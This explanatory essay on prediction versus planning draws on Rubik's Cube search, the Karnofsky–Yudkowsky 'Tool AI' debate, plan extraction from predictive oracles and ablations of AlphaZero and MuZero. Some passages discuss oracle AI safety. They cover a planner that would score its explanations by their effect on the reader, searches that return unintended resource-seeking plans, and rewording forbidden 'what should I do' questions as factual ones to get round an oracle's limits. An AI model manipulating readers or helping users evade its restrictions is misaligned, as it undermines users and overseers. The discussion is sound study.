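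A simple estimate adds up the moves each edge piece would need to reach its solved position on its own, then divides by four, because every turn moves four edge pieces. This averages 5.5 moves. Korf's better estimate uses *pattern databases*, which are tables of exact distances for a simplified puzzle. The eight corner pieces alone have only 88,179,840 arrangements. The program works outward from the solved cube, one turn at a time, and records how many moves each arrangement takes. Two more tables cover six edge pieces each. The estimate is the largest of the three distances, and it averages 8.9 moves. The tables took about an hour to compute and filled 82 megabytes.

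| Distance estimate | Time for a complete search to 18 moves |
|---|---|
| None | about 11 million years |
| Edge pieces one by one | over 250 years |
| Three precomputed tables | under four weeks |

The first figure is the number of move sequences, about 2.5 × 10²⁰, divided by the program's speed of 700,000 positions a second. The other two are Korf's estimates. At that speed, the ten cubes averaged about six days each, less than a full search would take, because the program stops when it finds a solution.

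Every row has the same perfect predictor, so the difference comes entirely from guidance. The guidance contains no outside knowledge of good play. Korf got it by running the predictor for an hour on simplified puzzles, a clear case of amortized planning. The same tables work for any single target position if the pieces are relabeled so that the target counts as solved. A goal that many positions satisfy, such as getting one face to a single colour, needs new tables because the old ones could overestimate the distance to it.

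Korf found that the number of positions searched is roughly the number of possible positions divided by the number of table entries, so doubling the memory should halve the search. For his tables this formula predicts 250 billion positions, and the searches for the ten cubes averaged 353 billion. Grumser (2022), in a thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, built nearly a terabyte of tables and found that the relation still held. A table with every position's exact distance from the solution would take up about 27 million terabytes, but it would remove the need for deep search. A planner could look one move ahead, pick any turn that reduces the distance, and repeat.

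In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube to argue that good prediction doesn't by itself produce good planning. He wrote that it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves any position in at most 20. The dates are right. *God's Number is 20*, by Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues, gives 1995 for the first result and 2010 for its own proof of the second. But Yudkowsky also wrote that "we still can't compute the actual, minimum solution to all Cubes", which is true only if "all" means every position taken together. Korf's method for finding a shortest solution to any one cube had been available for 15 years, and by 2010 a good desktop computer could find one for a random cube about every three seconds.

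Doing it for the entire collection would have been very expensive. Rokicki and colleagues used symmetry to cut the task to about 10¹⁸ positions and solved them in large batches. At their rate for shortest solutions, that would still have taken one desktop about 17,000 years. They needed only to show that 20 moves are enough, and accepting any solution that short brought the job down to 35 years of computing, which Google donated. On single random cubes the same relaxation made the program about 10,000 times faster. (For cubes of any size, *Solving the Rubik's Cube Optimally is NP-complete* (2017) proves what its title states, so the demand for the shortest solution is where the known hardness lies.)

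Yudkowsky's main point still holds after the correction. Anyone could simulate a Rubik's Cube from the start, but good planners for it took years of research. The example should also worry anyone who hopes that a predictor is harmless without a planner, because once Korf had the right idea, the missing part was a standard search algorithm and 82 megabytes of tables that a single workstation produced in an hour.

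### What more computing power buys

With unlimited computation, a loop that tries every sequence of turns, shortest first, solves any cube optimally, and AIXI's planner needs only its $\max$ and $\sum$ operators. With limited computation, the same loop is nearly useless, and faster hardware helps little. Each further move multiplies the number of sequences by about 13.3, so a computer a thousand times faster extends a blind search of the cube by fewer than three moves. In the example with 4 actions and 4 observations, the same speedup adds two and a half steps. Korf's tables raised the average estimate by only 3.4 moves over the simple estimate, and this cut the search time from 250 years to four weeks.

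## Must an oracle that answers "What should I do?" already have planned?

Someone with a scrambled Rubik's Cube could ask an oracle which turns solve it, and with a correct answer of 18 turns, they would not need to search at all. If producing that answer takes planning, the oracle contains more than a predictor, and we can learn little from its success about what prediction alone can do.

Yudkowsky argued over this question in 2012 with Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on how to give a superintelligent AI goals that suit humanity. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, an AI that has no goals and only informs its user.

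### Karnofsky's loop

The design goes back to an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, first discussed a program of two lines, which predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction. Two days later Karnofsky compared the system to Google Maps, which takes a goal and returns instructions. Three days after that he wrote out a longer program, which comes to this:

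```
objective = build_objective(user_request)
best_score = lowest possible
for each action in all_possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = objective(outcome)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a function that scores outcomes. Karnofsky assumed that this requires only a human-level understanding of what the user wants. The loop then goes through a fixed list of actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, and keeps the action if its outcome scores higher than the best so far. The predictor would use the same method as the human brain, with faster hardware and far more data. The last line displays the highest-scoring action in parts, much as a map displays a route, with predictions for different times and assumptions.

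In five days the proposal had gone from answering predictive queries to answering prescriptive ones, through the addition of an objective and a loop. Karnofsky argued that only the predictor had to do anything that existing people and computers couldn't. He asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn picked the predictor. Neither remarked on the list of all possible actions, though a 200-word plan drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words is one of 10⁸⁰⁰ possible sequences. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but a program that skips the gibberish is already choosing which candidates to consider.

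*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) presented the idea as a contrast between tools and agents. Both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including other actions that scored well, while an agent carries out the highest-scoring action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose the summary whenever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and that nearly all modern software allows this separation.

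On this account, a tool plans as much as an agent does. Karnofsky tentatively suggested that intelligence inherently involves considering several actions and scoring each one. So he and Yudkowsky agreed that the proposed system would plan, but disagreed about how much work the planning would take and what could go wrong with it.

### Yudkowsky's reply

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* lists four parts of the design that Yudkowsky calls "magical", meaning only that nobody has yet explained how they work: the understanding of what the user wants, the world model, the planner, and the explanation to the user.

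The loop hides the planner's role. Like Google Maps, a general planner couldn't check every possible plan, so the plan it finds would depend partly on which plans its search method reaches easily. Two oracles with the same predictor and objective but different search methods could therefore recommend different plans, and neither plan would necessarily be the best.

Karnofsky claimed that the predictor was the only part that needed a breakthrough. The objection refutes that claim, because for most problems worth asking an oracle about, somebody would also have to invent a way of finding plans. It would be unfair to criticize his program for being slow, since it was a sketch.

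Explaining the plan to the user raises a separate problem. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of move sequences, which is too large for a person to follow. A designer might therefore add "the user must understand the plan" to the objective, but the program would then score its own statements by their effect on the person reading them. A reader of the debate gave the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will soon die of it whatever he does, and he kills himself in despair, which satisfies the request because the disease is gone without spending any money.

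In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Karnofsky proposed computing the plan first and then printing it with a fixed procedure that doesn't optimize for any objective. The user could ask about the plan's effects, and another fixed procedure would answer. This seems to block the reply that killed the patient, because the program scores each plan as if somebody were going to follow it and doesn't score the effect of reading the report. *Superintelligence 16*, an online reading group's discussion of a chapter by Nick Bostrom, contains a similar proposal called "Ivory Tower AI". Such a system would plan as though it controlled the user's decisions directly, then write out the plan by preset rules.

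Yudkowsky answered that a fixed procedure still has to select which effects to mention. Two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house might differ only in whether her music collection survives. A list of every consequence would never end, and a shorter list has to reflect what people care about. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps also calculates in ways its users couldn't follow but still shows them what they need to know.

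Google Maps can do this because its designers knew in advance what drivers care about, such as time and distance. Nobody has such a list for plans in general. So Karnofsky's remedy removes the incentive to mislead the user, but the user may still never hear about the music collection.

### Planning, acting and wanting

Karnofsky relied on the fact that route planners plan constantly and are harmless. This shows that planning is different from acting and from wanting. *Acting* is carrying out a plan, and *wanting* here means having an objective that lasts from one question to the next and steers whatever the system does. A route planner finds a route but doesn't carry it out, and it discards the destination as soon as the user closes the window. Acting can also occur without planning, as in a thermostat. Karnofsky called it a category error to say that a tool "wants" anything.

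Some definitions ignore these differences. One member of the reading group suggested that a process has a goal if it tends to move the world toward certain states. By that definition, Google Maps has the goal of putting the shortest route on a screen, and a nuclear explosion has goals too. Another member replied that a tool, unlike an agent, does nothing until somebody uses it, which is closer to what Karnofsky meant.

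Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) conclude in *Thinking inside the box* that even an oracle is hard to control. Karnofsky objected that they seem to picture an agent trapped in a box that must contain its aims. A tool in his sense has no such aims.

In a separate discussion of tools in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a powerful search can be dangerous even if the system never executes a plan, because the search returns whatever meets the stated criterion, including solutions that nobody intended. Suppose the planner's objective is to empty the delivery van as soon as possible. If it considers only the possible orders of the ten stops, the worst it can recommend is a slow round. If it considers any instructions to the driver, the best plan by that criterion is to tip all ten parcels out at the depot gate, whether or not anyone carries it out.

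A dispatcher would spot the problem at once, which is the reason to have a tool report its plans instead of carrying them out. This protection is weaker when people can't judge the answer. Yudkowsky imagines an oracle that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer, which its users couldn't verify for themselves.

Checking plans is also unlikely to help if acceptable ones are too rare. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an essay based on a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that most plans that would cure cancer involve acquiring resources, mostly in ways that are bad for people. If only one working plan in a thousand were acceptable, someone who asked for 100 working plans and judged each one perfectly would have a 9.5% chance of finding an acceptable one.

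The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the essay has no measured figure to replace it. One commenter replaced "cure cancer" with tasks ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument reads the same each time, but it is plainly wrong about chess, since chess programs search huge numbers of positions and return only chess moves. Another commenter guessed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The van example supports the part about isolation, and so does chess, since a program that considers only legal moves can do no worse than lose a game.

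Bostrom was also concerned about how the search is run. A sophisticated search involves deciding where to look, which data to gather and how to use computing power, and a plan for doing this well might include acquiring more computers. This makes planning harder to separate from acting, because searching is itself an activity that uses resources.

Karnofsky's tool takes its data as given and tells the user if more data would help. This is a good answer for a search that somebody wrote and can inspect. One member of the reading group pointed out that you can pause an ordinary constraint solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions) and say exactly what its next steps will be, even though you can't predict its final result. The same member made an exception for less transparent searches, such as those that use neural networks. That exception is large, since neural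 networks guide many of the best planners. Another member proposed giving the oracle a fixed amount of energy for each question, after which it must halt. That would limit what the search can do while it runs, but finding a bad plan may take little energy.

### The argument from rarity

Karnofsky's tool contains a loop that anyone can read. An oracle might instead be a trained network with no visible search in it, and there is an argument that planning must have taken place even then. Karnofsky quotes an early version from Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, which claims that an AI needs goals even to answer questions, partly because it has to pick its answers out of the space of all possible responses. Applied to plans, the argument runs:

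1. Among all the possible plans for a hard task, very few work.
2. The oracle reliably names one that works.
3. So some process selected that plan from among the others.

A good answer is evidence of selection only when few possible plans would work, which depends on the task. Hardly any molecules cure a given disease, while most ways of setting out for the airport will get you there eventually.

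Even when very few plans would work, a system can find one without trying alternatives. There are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to order twenty numbered parcels, and only one runs from lowest to highest. Merge sort, a standard method that sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves, finds that order in at most 69 comparisons of two parcels, without ever considering a complete order and rejecting it. The method works because people proved in advance that its steps always end in a sorted list.

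One working plan doesn't show that an oracle is reliable, because it could be luck. Luck is easy to rule out if the user can tell whether plans work. If one plan in a thousand works, the chance that three blind guesses all succeed is one in a billion. When nobody can test the plans, the user can see only whether they look good. An oracle whose trainers rewarded good-looking plans may reliably name convincing ones, but from that we could infer only that some process selected for being convincing.

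If good answers are rare and the oracle finds them reliably, it is hard to deny that some process selected them. Montañez's theorem implies that a strategy that does much better than chance is itself too rare to be an accident. But selection is a much weaker notion than planning. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the same argument applied to beliefs: few of the things an oracle could believe are correct, so some process must have selected the correct ones. That is true, but it applies to a weather forecast as well as a military campaign. A forecaster who predicts 18 degrees has selected that number from many for its accuracy. If this were planning, every predictor would be a planner, and distinguishing the two would be useless.

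A plan is the result of planning only if something selected it because of what would happen if someone followed it. The argument can establish that such selection occurred, because whether a plan works depends on its results. If an oracle's plans keep working across many tasks, something must at some point have responded to whether such plans work. That response could have come through a forecast, a proof, or a long series of failures. The argument doesn't establish which it was or when it happened.

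### Who did the planning, and when

The oracle may be repeating a plan that somebody else made. Very few sequences of kitchen operations produce mayonnaise, but a cookbook can give you one without comparing alternatives, because cooks already compared them through many failed attempts. Finding one recipe among a million still takes about 20 bits of selection, but the reader only has to match a title to a question, without forecasting what any recipe would produce.

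Retrieval stops working when the situation is new. If a cook runs out of eggs and nobody has written a suitable recipe without them, someone or something must work out a substitute. To test whether an oracle does more than retrieve, we should ask questions that nobody has answered before and change details that ought to change the plan. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the oracle searches when asked, because it could be applying a method worked out beforehand, as merge sort does when it sorts a new list.

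The selection may also have happened in training, as in amortized planning. A network trained to reproduce a slow planner's routes might give good routes at once, even in a town that wasn't in the training data, although the planner, a separate program, compared routes earlier. The network might also do something like a search internally, but only experiments on it could show whether it does.

So an oracle doesn't necessarily have to plan in order to say what to do, but a reliably good answer to a hard question of this kind does contain the result of planning. The oracle may have done that planning when it received the question or during training, or people may have done it long before the oracle existed. An oracle that only repeats those people's plans can give them to anyone who asks, but someone still has to do the planning for a problem that nobody has solved.

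## Can plans be extracted from an oracle that only makes predictions?

A designer who wants to keep an oracle from planning might forbid every question of the form "what should I do?" and allow only questions about what is true or what will happen. But a user can easily reword a forbidden question as a permitted one. The amount of planning needed to answer it depends on what the oracle has to work out, which is hard to tell from the wording.

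### Asking whether a plan exists

The 20-switch lock from earlier has only one working setting. The user asks a factual question, "Is there a setting that opens the lock and has switch 1 up?", and puts switch 1 up if the answer is yes or down if it is no. The user then asks whether there is a setting that opens the lock with switch 1 in that position and switch 2 up. Continuing this way, the user has the whole code after 20 questions.

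Complexity theorists call this a *search-to-decision reduction*, because it turns the problem of finding a solution into a series of questions about whether one exists. It works for any plan that can be written as a string of bits. The earlier plan with 300 yes-or-no decisions would take 300 questions, plus one at the start if the user doesn't know whether any plan works. If several plans work, the procedure finds one of them.

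The user only kept notes, so the oracle did the searching. The first question covers 524,288 settings, and an oracle that could only try them on a simulated lock might have to try all of them before answering no. The second question covers 262,144 settings, and the number keeps halving until the last question covers one. The total is up to 1,048,575 trials, about the same as trying every setting. The user needs only 20 questions because each answer gives the result of searching half the remaining settings.

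The reduction also shows that answering these questions is about as hard as planning. If an oracle had a fast method for answering them about an NP-complete planning problem, the user could find plans quickly by asking one question per bit.

Determining whether a solution exists can be much easier than finding one. Fast tests can show that a 600-digit number has factors other than 1 and itself without finding any, but nobody has published a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. Yes-or-no answers reveal the solution when the user is free to ask about part of it. The user could learn the smallest factor in about 1,000 questions by asking whether there is one below a stated number and halving the range each time.

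The same information can come from an ordinary forecasting question: "If I put switch 1 up and set the others at random, what is the chance that the lock opens?" The exact answer is 1 in 524,288 if switch 1 belongs up, and zero if it doesn't. An oracle that estimates the chance by simulating 10,000 random settings would return zero about 98% of the time even when the switch belongs up. That is an excellent forecast by everyday standards, but it is useless for opening the lock. So two oracles can both forecast well on the same question even though only the one with the exact answer has done the search.

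Errors also build up over a long series of questions. If each answer is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the user gets the right 20-switch code 82% of the time but the right 300-decision plan only 5% of the time.

### Asking what went with success

Another way round the rule is to describe a success and ask what led to it. Suppose doctors treat a disease with a standard drug half the time and with a new drug once in a thousand cases. The standard drug cures 30% of patients and the new one cures 90% (the figures are invented). The user asks, "This patient recovered. Which drug did the doctor use?" Bayes' rule gives the answer:

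$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{action})\, P(\text{action})}{P(\text{success})}$$

The numerator is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the standard drug and 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for the new drug, so the standard drug is about 167 times as likely. Doctors use it 500 times as often, and the new drug's cure rate is only three times as high. The answer is correct, but it reflects what doctors usually do as well as what works, so anyone who took it as advice would get the worse drug.

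A user who also knows how often doctors use each drug can divide by that frequency to get the correct ratio of cure rates, one to three. This amounts to asking "what happens if I do this?" about each drug and comparing the answers, so the user is again running the loop in Karnofsky's tool.

Some AI agents choose actions by conditioning on success. In return-conditioned supervised learning, a network learns from records of past behaviour, each labelled with its *return*, the total reward that followed. To use the network as an agent, the programmer asks it for the action that goes with a high return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) point out in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that with unlimited data this method gives exactly the Bayes formula above, so the new policy is the old behaviour with its probabilities reweighted.

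In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, a good action works 99% of the time and a bad one works 1% of the time. The agents in the records took the good action only 1% of the time, so they succeeded about 2% of the time, and the two actions are equally common among their successes. An agent that copies the successes therefore succeeds 50% of the time, while one that always took the good action would succeed 99% of the time.

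Asking for a higher return can lead to worse results, because it selects for luck. In another of their examples, one action gives a certain reward of 0.99, and the other gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. Only the gamble can return 1, so an agent asked for a return of 1 always gambles. Asking for a higher return than any in the data also tends to fail. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the performance of such agents follows the requested return up to about the best in the data and then drops sharply.

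Conditioning does work well when luck plays little part. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the agent falls short of the requested return by at most

$$\epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2$$

on average. Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\epsilon$ is the greatest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and $\alpha$ is the chance that the recorded behaviour achieves the requested return. (The requested return must also go down by whatever reward the agent has already collected.) In a world without chance, $\epsilon$ is zero, and an agent that asks for the best possible return will get it, provided that the recorded behaviour sometimes does.

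That condition is hard to meet. Rubik's Cube involves no chance, so in theory one could solve it by asking the oracle for the first turn of a successful 18-turn solution. But 18 random turns solve a scrambled cube only about once in 4 × 10¹⁹ attempts. Any feasible collection of random attempts would almost certainly contain no successes, so an oracle that answered correctly would have to find the solution some other way.

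Bayes' rule limits how much selection this kind of question can involve. Conditioning on success multiplies an action's probability by $P(\text{success} \mid \text{action})/P(\text{success})$, which is at most $1/P(\text{success})$. If half of all attempts succeed, no action can become more than twice as likely, which is one bit of selection, so the answer is mostly imitation. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the limit is about 20 bits. For example, the correct answer to "The lock opened on the first random setting. What was the setting?" is the whole code.

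Records can also mislead because the people in them knew something that the records leave out. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a trader who can tell whether a share price will rise, and who buys or sells accordingly. If a predictor is trained on the trades but not on what the trader knew, every purchase and sale in its data made a profit, so it forecasts a profit for either action. A user who picks one without the trader's knowledge will lose half the time. Comparing success rates doesn't help here, because the forecasts describe what happens when the trader acts, not when the user does.

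One experiment used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct positions in every game, while the correct positions of the other five changed between games. The recorded players always knew the full code. A network trained on these games learned to treat its own guesses as if an expert had made them, and was far too confident that they would open the lock. Further training on its own attempts cut a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

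### Asking what a choice is worth

The user could instead ask for the value of each option and pick the highest. Suppose door A leads to a sure 5, while door B leads to a room with ten exits, one worth 10 and nine worth nothing. What door B is worth depends on who chooses the exit:

$$Q^{\pi}(B) = \sum_{e} \pi(e)\, U(e) = 1 \qquad\qquad Q^{*}(B) = \max_{e} U(e) = 10$$

$U(e)$ is the value of exit $e$, and $\pi(e)$ is the probability that a visitor following policy $\pi$ takes it. The first forecast assumes the visitor picks an exit at random, and it is higher for door A. The second assumes the visitor picks the best exit, and it is higher for door B. Both forecasts accurately answer "what will I get if I go through door B?" under their own assumptions.

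To forecast the result of random choices, a predictor needs only an average, which it can estimate by simulating some random visits. To forecast the result of the best choices, it has to search the exits. With ten rooms in a row and ten exits from each, the search covers 10¹⁰ routes unless a shortcut is available. A user whose oracle assumes random choices can still do the search themselves, by asking about each exit in turn to find the one worth 10.

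The right forecast depends on the visitor. A visitor who can't tell the exits apart should expect 1, while one who can consult the oracle again inside the room should expect 10. In the second case, the oracle has to take its own later answers into account, so its predictions can change the outcome they predict.

The simple planner in Extended Tiger did not stand up because it assumed it would make poor choices later. Douglas and colleagues show that conditioning on success leads to the same mistake, which they call *predictor-policy incoherence*. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time regardless of later choices, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Two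 thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, even though choosing three diamonds guarantees a win.

A predictor that imitates the winners starts with a diamond a third of the time. When it does, it always plays diamonds afterwards, because every winner who started with a diamond did the same. It plays better than the players it learned from, but its first choice still reflects how badly they played after a diamond. Retraining the predictor on its own games gradually corrects this. A diamond start now wins every time and a heart start wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond.

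| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Predictor imitating winners | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After ten rounds | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to an optimal policy in the limit for any finite problem of this kind, as long as the original players take each available action some of the time. The planning takes place in the retraining, because the predictor never compares whole plans. In each round, it only predicts what the winners among the previous round's players did.

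Another test of this method used noughts and crosses, with a network trained on all 255,168 possible games. Moving first against a random opponent, and counting a draw as half a win, the network scored 0.57 when it predicted ordinary play and 0.71 when it predicted the play of winners. One round of retraining raised the score to 0.82, and a second raised it to 0.83. This is still well short of optimal play, which beats a random opponent nearly every time.

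### Getting a predictor out of a planner

One can also extract forecasts from a system that only outputs the actions it would take. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of goals, its choices reveal the probabilities that govern its world.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot picks up a parcel successfully 70% of the time, and the user wants to estimate that rate from the robot's choices alone. The user gives it a goal that it can meet in two ways: raise its left arm and then succeed in at most $k$ of its next ten attempts, or raise its right arm and then succeed in more than $k$. The goal dictates what the robot does at each attempt, so it can't fail on purpose. With $k = 6$, the left-arm bet wins 35% of the time, so a good robot raises its right arm. With $k = 7$, the left-arm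 bet wins 62% of the time, so the robot raises its left. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

For the general result, let $p$ be the probability that some action in some state leads to a particular next state, and let $\hat{p}$ be the estimate. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. Suppose that on every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Then

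$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives an estimate within 0.071 of the true value at depth 1,001.

The user can find the switching point by repeatedly halving the range of $k$, so a bet on 1,000 attempts takes about ten questions for each probability. A planner that can handle such bets is therefore also a usable predictor, but getting plans from a predictor can require an enormous search.

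The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove separately that even perfect choices by such an agent put no limits on the probabilities. To choose well, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal, but not how likely that action is to reach it. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal and would reveal nothing about the probabilities.

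The error bound is also weak for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, at depth 101 and with $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate can be off by nearly five times that probability. A model extracted in this way could therefore omit a one-in-a-thousand accident. The theorem assumes a finite world with fixed rules, in which the agent sees everything. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible accidents.

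Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that don't see everything and, if $\delta$ is below one half, to agents that choose partly at random. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also drop the requirement that the agent sees everything, for worlds that restart after each episode.

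Requiring an agent to do nearly as well as possible on every goal is a strong assumption. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that chooses without randomness and looks only at the current state and the goal can't keep any fixed $\delta$ below 1 as goals get deeper. They instead bound the error for one probability at a time, using only goals that depend on that probability. With $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, their bound at depth 101 is 0.037, half the earlier one, but it never falls below 0.031. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent in a world that people already understand but can't be used to learn about an unknown one.

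Richens and colleagues tested a simplified extraction method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But the agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit learned model, so the experiment tests the extraction method and provides no evidence that agents built without a model acquire one.

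For agents without an explicit model, the argument rests on the theorem, which concerns the information in an agent's choices, not how the agent makes them. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, and a user could work out the world's probabilities from it by offering bets. But looking up an entry involves neither forecasting nor search, because whoever filled in the table did both beforehand.

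## What happens to game-playing systems when search or learned guidance is removed?

Researchers can switch off one part of a trained game-playing system and measure how much worse it plays. The three best-studied systems are from DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero (2017) plays Go. AlphaZero, the subject of *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), applies the same method to other board games. MuZero (2019) plays Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and 57 Atari video games. All three combine a tree search with a neural network that supplies both a policy and a value estimate. Because the main experiments on these systems date from 2017 to 2023, they are better evidence about how search and learned guidance work together than about today's strongest systems.

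### How the search picks a move

Given a position $s$, the network returns a probability $P(s,a)$ for each move $a$, which is the policy, and a number $v$ that estimates how well the game will go from there. To choose a move, the program runs hundreds of *simulations*, each of which normally adds one imagined position to a tree. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide each simulation into three stages:

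1. *Selection.* Starting from the real position, the program follows moves already in the tree until it picks one that it hasn't tried.
2. *Expansion.* The predictor gives the position after that move. The network evaluates the new position once, and the program stores the policy and the value.
3. *Backup.* The program carries the new value back along the path, updating each move's average value $Q$ and visit count $N$.

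During selection, the program picks the move with the highest sum of average value and a bonus:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \right]$$

The value estimate enters through $Q$ and the policy through the bonus. A move's bonus shrinks as the program visits that move and grows as it visits other moves. In MuZero, $c$ starts at 1.25 and reaches only 1.29 after 800 visits.

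In this invented example, 100 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves. Values run from 0 for a sure loss to 1 for a sure win.

| Move | Policy | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79% | 90 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| B | 20% | 10 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| C | 1% | 0 | 0 (no visits yet) | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The next simulation goes to B. If the averages for A and B stay the same, C has to wait until about 2,100 simulations have passed. MuZero runs only 800 per move in board games, so it would never look at C, even if C won by force. With a policy of one third for each move, C would get a visit within the first ten simulations. (In training, the program adds some random noise to the policy at the real position, which gives unlikely moves more of a chance.)

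AlphaZero's policy steers the search toward certain branches, and its value estimate means it doesn't have to play each branch to the end. When the simulations are over, the program plays the most-visited move, as *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) explains. The search in MC-AIXI-CTW had the same outline but used no learned guidance.

### Rules or a learned model

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have a perfect predictor because programmers gave them the rules. Their search uses the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero uses a learned model inside the search tree instead of the rules. It receives a list of legal moves only for the real position. Its imagined games can continue past the end, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value.

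In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero, which plans with a learned model instead of the rules, was slightly stronger than AlphaZero. Although MuZero trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, it matched search with a perfect model when both had up to ten seconds per move. Longer searches helped much less in the Atari games, where scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move and then fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a less accurate model.

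### AlphaGo Zero without its search

For *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a tournament between several Go programs, with five seconds per move. They also entered AlphaGo Zero's network without its search, which played whichever move its policy gave the highest probability.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
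| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Removing the search lowered the system's Elo rating by 2,130 points. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. By the usual formula, a 2,130-point lead gives the full system odds of about 200,000 to one against the version without search. No match could confirm odds that long, but the full system is clearly much stronger.

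The network was still a strong player without search. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, used search running on 176 graphics processors, yet its Elo rating was only 89 points higher. At that difference, the network alone would be expected to win about 37% of games between them. Search therefore seems essential if we compare the network with the full system, but optional if we compare it with earlier champions.

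Silver and colleagues also raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by some 1,200 points by improving the guidance while keeping the search, rules and thinking time the same. They trained four networks on one fixed set of games and put each into the system's search. A newer network design added over 600 points, and combining the policy and the value estimate in one network added about 600 more.

### Search during training and search during play

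A system like MuZero uses search at three points. Search supplies the targets that the policy learns to match, it chooses the moves in the training games, and it chooses the moves in the finished system. Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses by training five variants of MuZero on eight tasks:

- the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and Minipacman, a toy version of the former with randomly generated mazes
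- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and Go on a 9×9 board
- three simulated control tasks: Acrobot (swinging up and balancing a double pendulum), Cheetah (running) and Humanoid (standing up)

They scaled the scores so that 0% is the performance of an untrained network and 100% is that of full MuZero.

| Variant | Policy learns from | Moves in training games | Moves in the final test | Median score |
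|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step of lookahead | Policy alone | Policy alone | 46.7% |
| Data | One step of lookahead | Search | Policy alone | 66.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy alone | Policy alone | 68.5% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Search | Policy alone | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Search | Search | 100% |

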